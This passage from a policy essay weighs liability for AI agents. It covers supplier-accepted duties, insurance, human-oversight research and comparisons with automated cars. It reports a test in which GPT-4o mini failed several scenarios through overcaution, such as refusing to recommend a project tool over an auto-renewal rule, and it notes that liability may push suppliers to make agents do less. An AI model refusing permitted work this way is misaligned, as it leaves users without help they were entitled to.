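### Suppliers that accept duties voluntarily

Legislation may be unnecessary if suppliers compete by offering better terms. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) proposes this for the Loyal Agents project, which Stanford's Digital Economy Lab runs with Consumer Reports. A supplier would sign a contract that lists its duties, such as acting within its instructions, taking care and disclosing conflicts of interest. A separate file would record what the user has authorised, including spending limits, approved sellers and purchases that need confirmation.

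Consumer Reports' *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents*, drawing on work by Diana Stern, describes this approach as the contractor model. It falls between a fiduciary, who owes the user full loyalty, and a technology company that leaves all the risk with the user. A company that builds agents on Claude or GPT could accept such duties even if the AI model's supplier does not.

Greenwood also insists that the software enforce what the contract promises. If the supplier promises to ask before spending more than $200, the agent must be unable to spend more without asking. Greenwood calls a promise without such enforcement "performative, not loyal".

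Legal software provides a precedent. Its suppliers often agree to act as a law firm's confidential agent, because a client could lose legal privilege if the firm shared the client's secrets with an ordinary outside company. They accept this duty because law firms could not use the product otherwise. Most consumers lack that leverage, so the precedent is more encouraging for AI agents that serve lawyers, doctors and banks.

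In April 2026 Greenwood tested how OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old model, behaved under such a contract. An automatic check on whether users could confirm or correct a transaction found no breach in any of the 47 scenarios, but it also passed replies in which the model refused to act. A second model judged the full responses and found them satisfactory in 33 of the 40 consumer scenarios and all seven business ones. The rest failed because the model was too cautious. For example, it refused to recommend a project management tool because its instructions excluded subscriptions that renew automatically.

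The test checked what the model wrote, not what an agent did with real money, and it included no attacks or long tasks. It also gave a new form to the older objection that a supplier that accepts liability for an agent's mistakes has a reason to make the agent do less.

A duty can partly replace control. Cheong and colleagues point out that people can trust lawyers and brokers they cannot closely supervise because those professionals owe them duties and can be held accountable. A supplier that accepted similar duties, and had enough money to back them, could fairly offer its customers fewer controls.

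### Careless users and small developers

The control rule leaves users responsible for the risks they can manage, just as the Automated Vehicles Act leaves the user responsible for tampering with the car. This addresses the worry that users will take less care if someone else pays for their losses. Even with compensation, the owner of the deleted family photographs would have had good reason to keep a backup, since no payment could replace them. Suppliers can also be careless when their terms pass every loss to someone else.

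People may not get much better at catching mistakes when they have to pay for them. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 participants to review an AI system's suggestions. Paying some of them for good performance had no consistent effect on how well they did. People might try harder to protect their own savings than to earn a bonus in an experiment, but the result weakens the argument that liability keeps users alert.

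Small developers have a stronger objection, because they may be unable to pay for even one large loss. If the bookkeeping supplier charged each firm £60 a year, its £120,000 in revenue would not cover £200,000 in deletions. But it could afford the £30,000 delay, which would reduce the cost of deletions to £20,000, so liability gives it a reason to fix the product. A supplier with no affordable remedy might have to leave the market or raise its prices, which would be a loss to customers who were willing to take the risk.

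Rules can also allow for a company's size. The Department for Transport suggests that a self-driving company could use insurance or an overdraft to show it has enough money, in proportion to the number of cars it puts on the road.

Volunteers who publish free software need more than flexibility. Warner's bill treats a person who runs an agent for her own use as its provider. If she set up OpenClaw at home, she would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission before the agent could use a large platform's official interface for agents, and she would then owe herself duties she could not waive. Putting the duties on companies that sell agents or run them for others would make more sense. The EU's product liability law similarly exempts free software that nobody supplies commercially.

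### When a control makes things worse

The control rule could backfire by encouraging suppliers to add controls that mainly protect the supplier. A company that wants to keep its responsibility clause could add an approval prompt to every action and then argue that the user had control. This would worsen the moral crumple zone problem and leave the user worse off than before, because her approval of the mistake would be recorded in the logs.

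Research on human oversight suggests that this danger is serious. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green compared what 41 policies require of people with the evidence on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people generally cannot meet these requirements, and that the policies give agencies and vendors cover for using flawed systems. Green proposes requiring agencies to show that their planned oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

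Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers often add a person to an automated system without deciding what that person is for. They identify nine roles, which include correcting errors, slowing a process down and taking the blame. The roles have different requirements. For example, a person needs time, information and training to correct errors, but not to take the blame. Crootof, Kaminski and Price want the law to regulate the person and the machine as one system.

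Newer studies mostly support these doubts. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024) and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to help when the person was better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. A user who knows which tenant has a sagging ceiling may therefore add a lot, while one who approves unfamiliar commands may add very little. But these experiments measured average performance, and a person who rarely intervenes could still be worth having if they prevent one disaster.

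Beck and colleagues found that the work of checking can discourage people from doing it well. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct the errors they flagged. Users could likewise approve more of an agent's mistakes if they had to fix every action they rejected.

The best reply is to judge a control by its results. In Anthropic's experiment, fewer than one tester in seven refused a dangerous command when prompted, so such a prompt should not be enough to shift responsibility for those commands to the user. The supplier should have to show that ordinary users catch mistakes in time, because it can run the tests and they cannot. This would also encourage suppliers to use spending limits and delays, which require much less attention from users.

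### Where cars and agents differ

An automated car has one main task, and regulators can test it against people who already do that task. The draft principles in the government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) consultation require cars to drive at least as safely as careful and competent human drivers, a higher standard than the average driver meets. The principles cover skills such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules. No comparable test exists for an agent that may do tasks as different as tidying a folder and booking a plumber. A regulator could set one for narrower jobs, such as paying invoices, where the right answer is usually clear.

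Cars also need government authorisation before anyone can use them as automated vehicles, and drivers need a licence, but most AI agents need neither. Licensing every agent would be excessive because many only do low-risk tasks such as sorting emails, but a register naming one company responsible for each commercial agent would be cheap. That company could compensate the user and then try to recover the money from its suppliers.

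Agents are easier to control than automated cars in one respect, because they can usually wait for the user. An agent about to delete a database can usually wait for days, and if its user does not answer, the safe response is to do nothing. A car on a motorway cannot wait for its user to finish a phone call, so it needs an elaborate procedure for handing over control.

Compulsory insurance is probably the most important difference. When an insured automated car causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim and can then recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else at fault. The user-in-charge can also claim for their own injuries. Victims therefore do not have to prove which company made the mistake before being paid. Insurance also fills the gap in the control rule, because the insurer pays even when nobody could have prevented the crash.

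No equivalent duty covers AI agents in general, and insurers have moved both towards and away from covering AI risks. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI risks from some policies. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that point. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude harm arising from generative AI. A property firm whose insurer adopted such a clause might have no cover for the injured tenant's claim, even though the agent's terms made the firm responsible.

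Other companies sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 the Canadian start-up Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that pays when an AI system performs worse than expected. It could pay out after a faulty model update, but not if the agent made mistakes at its usual rate. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, audits agents against its own safety standard and offers insurance for those that pass.

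An insurer that has to pay for deletions has a good reason to check whether an agent's stop button and backups work. It could charge less for agents that delay permanent deletions, as home insurers do for houses with good locks. To set the discount, it would need to know how often agents delete things and how often the delay prevents a loss, but the companies with those figures have published very few.
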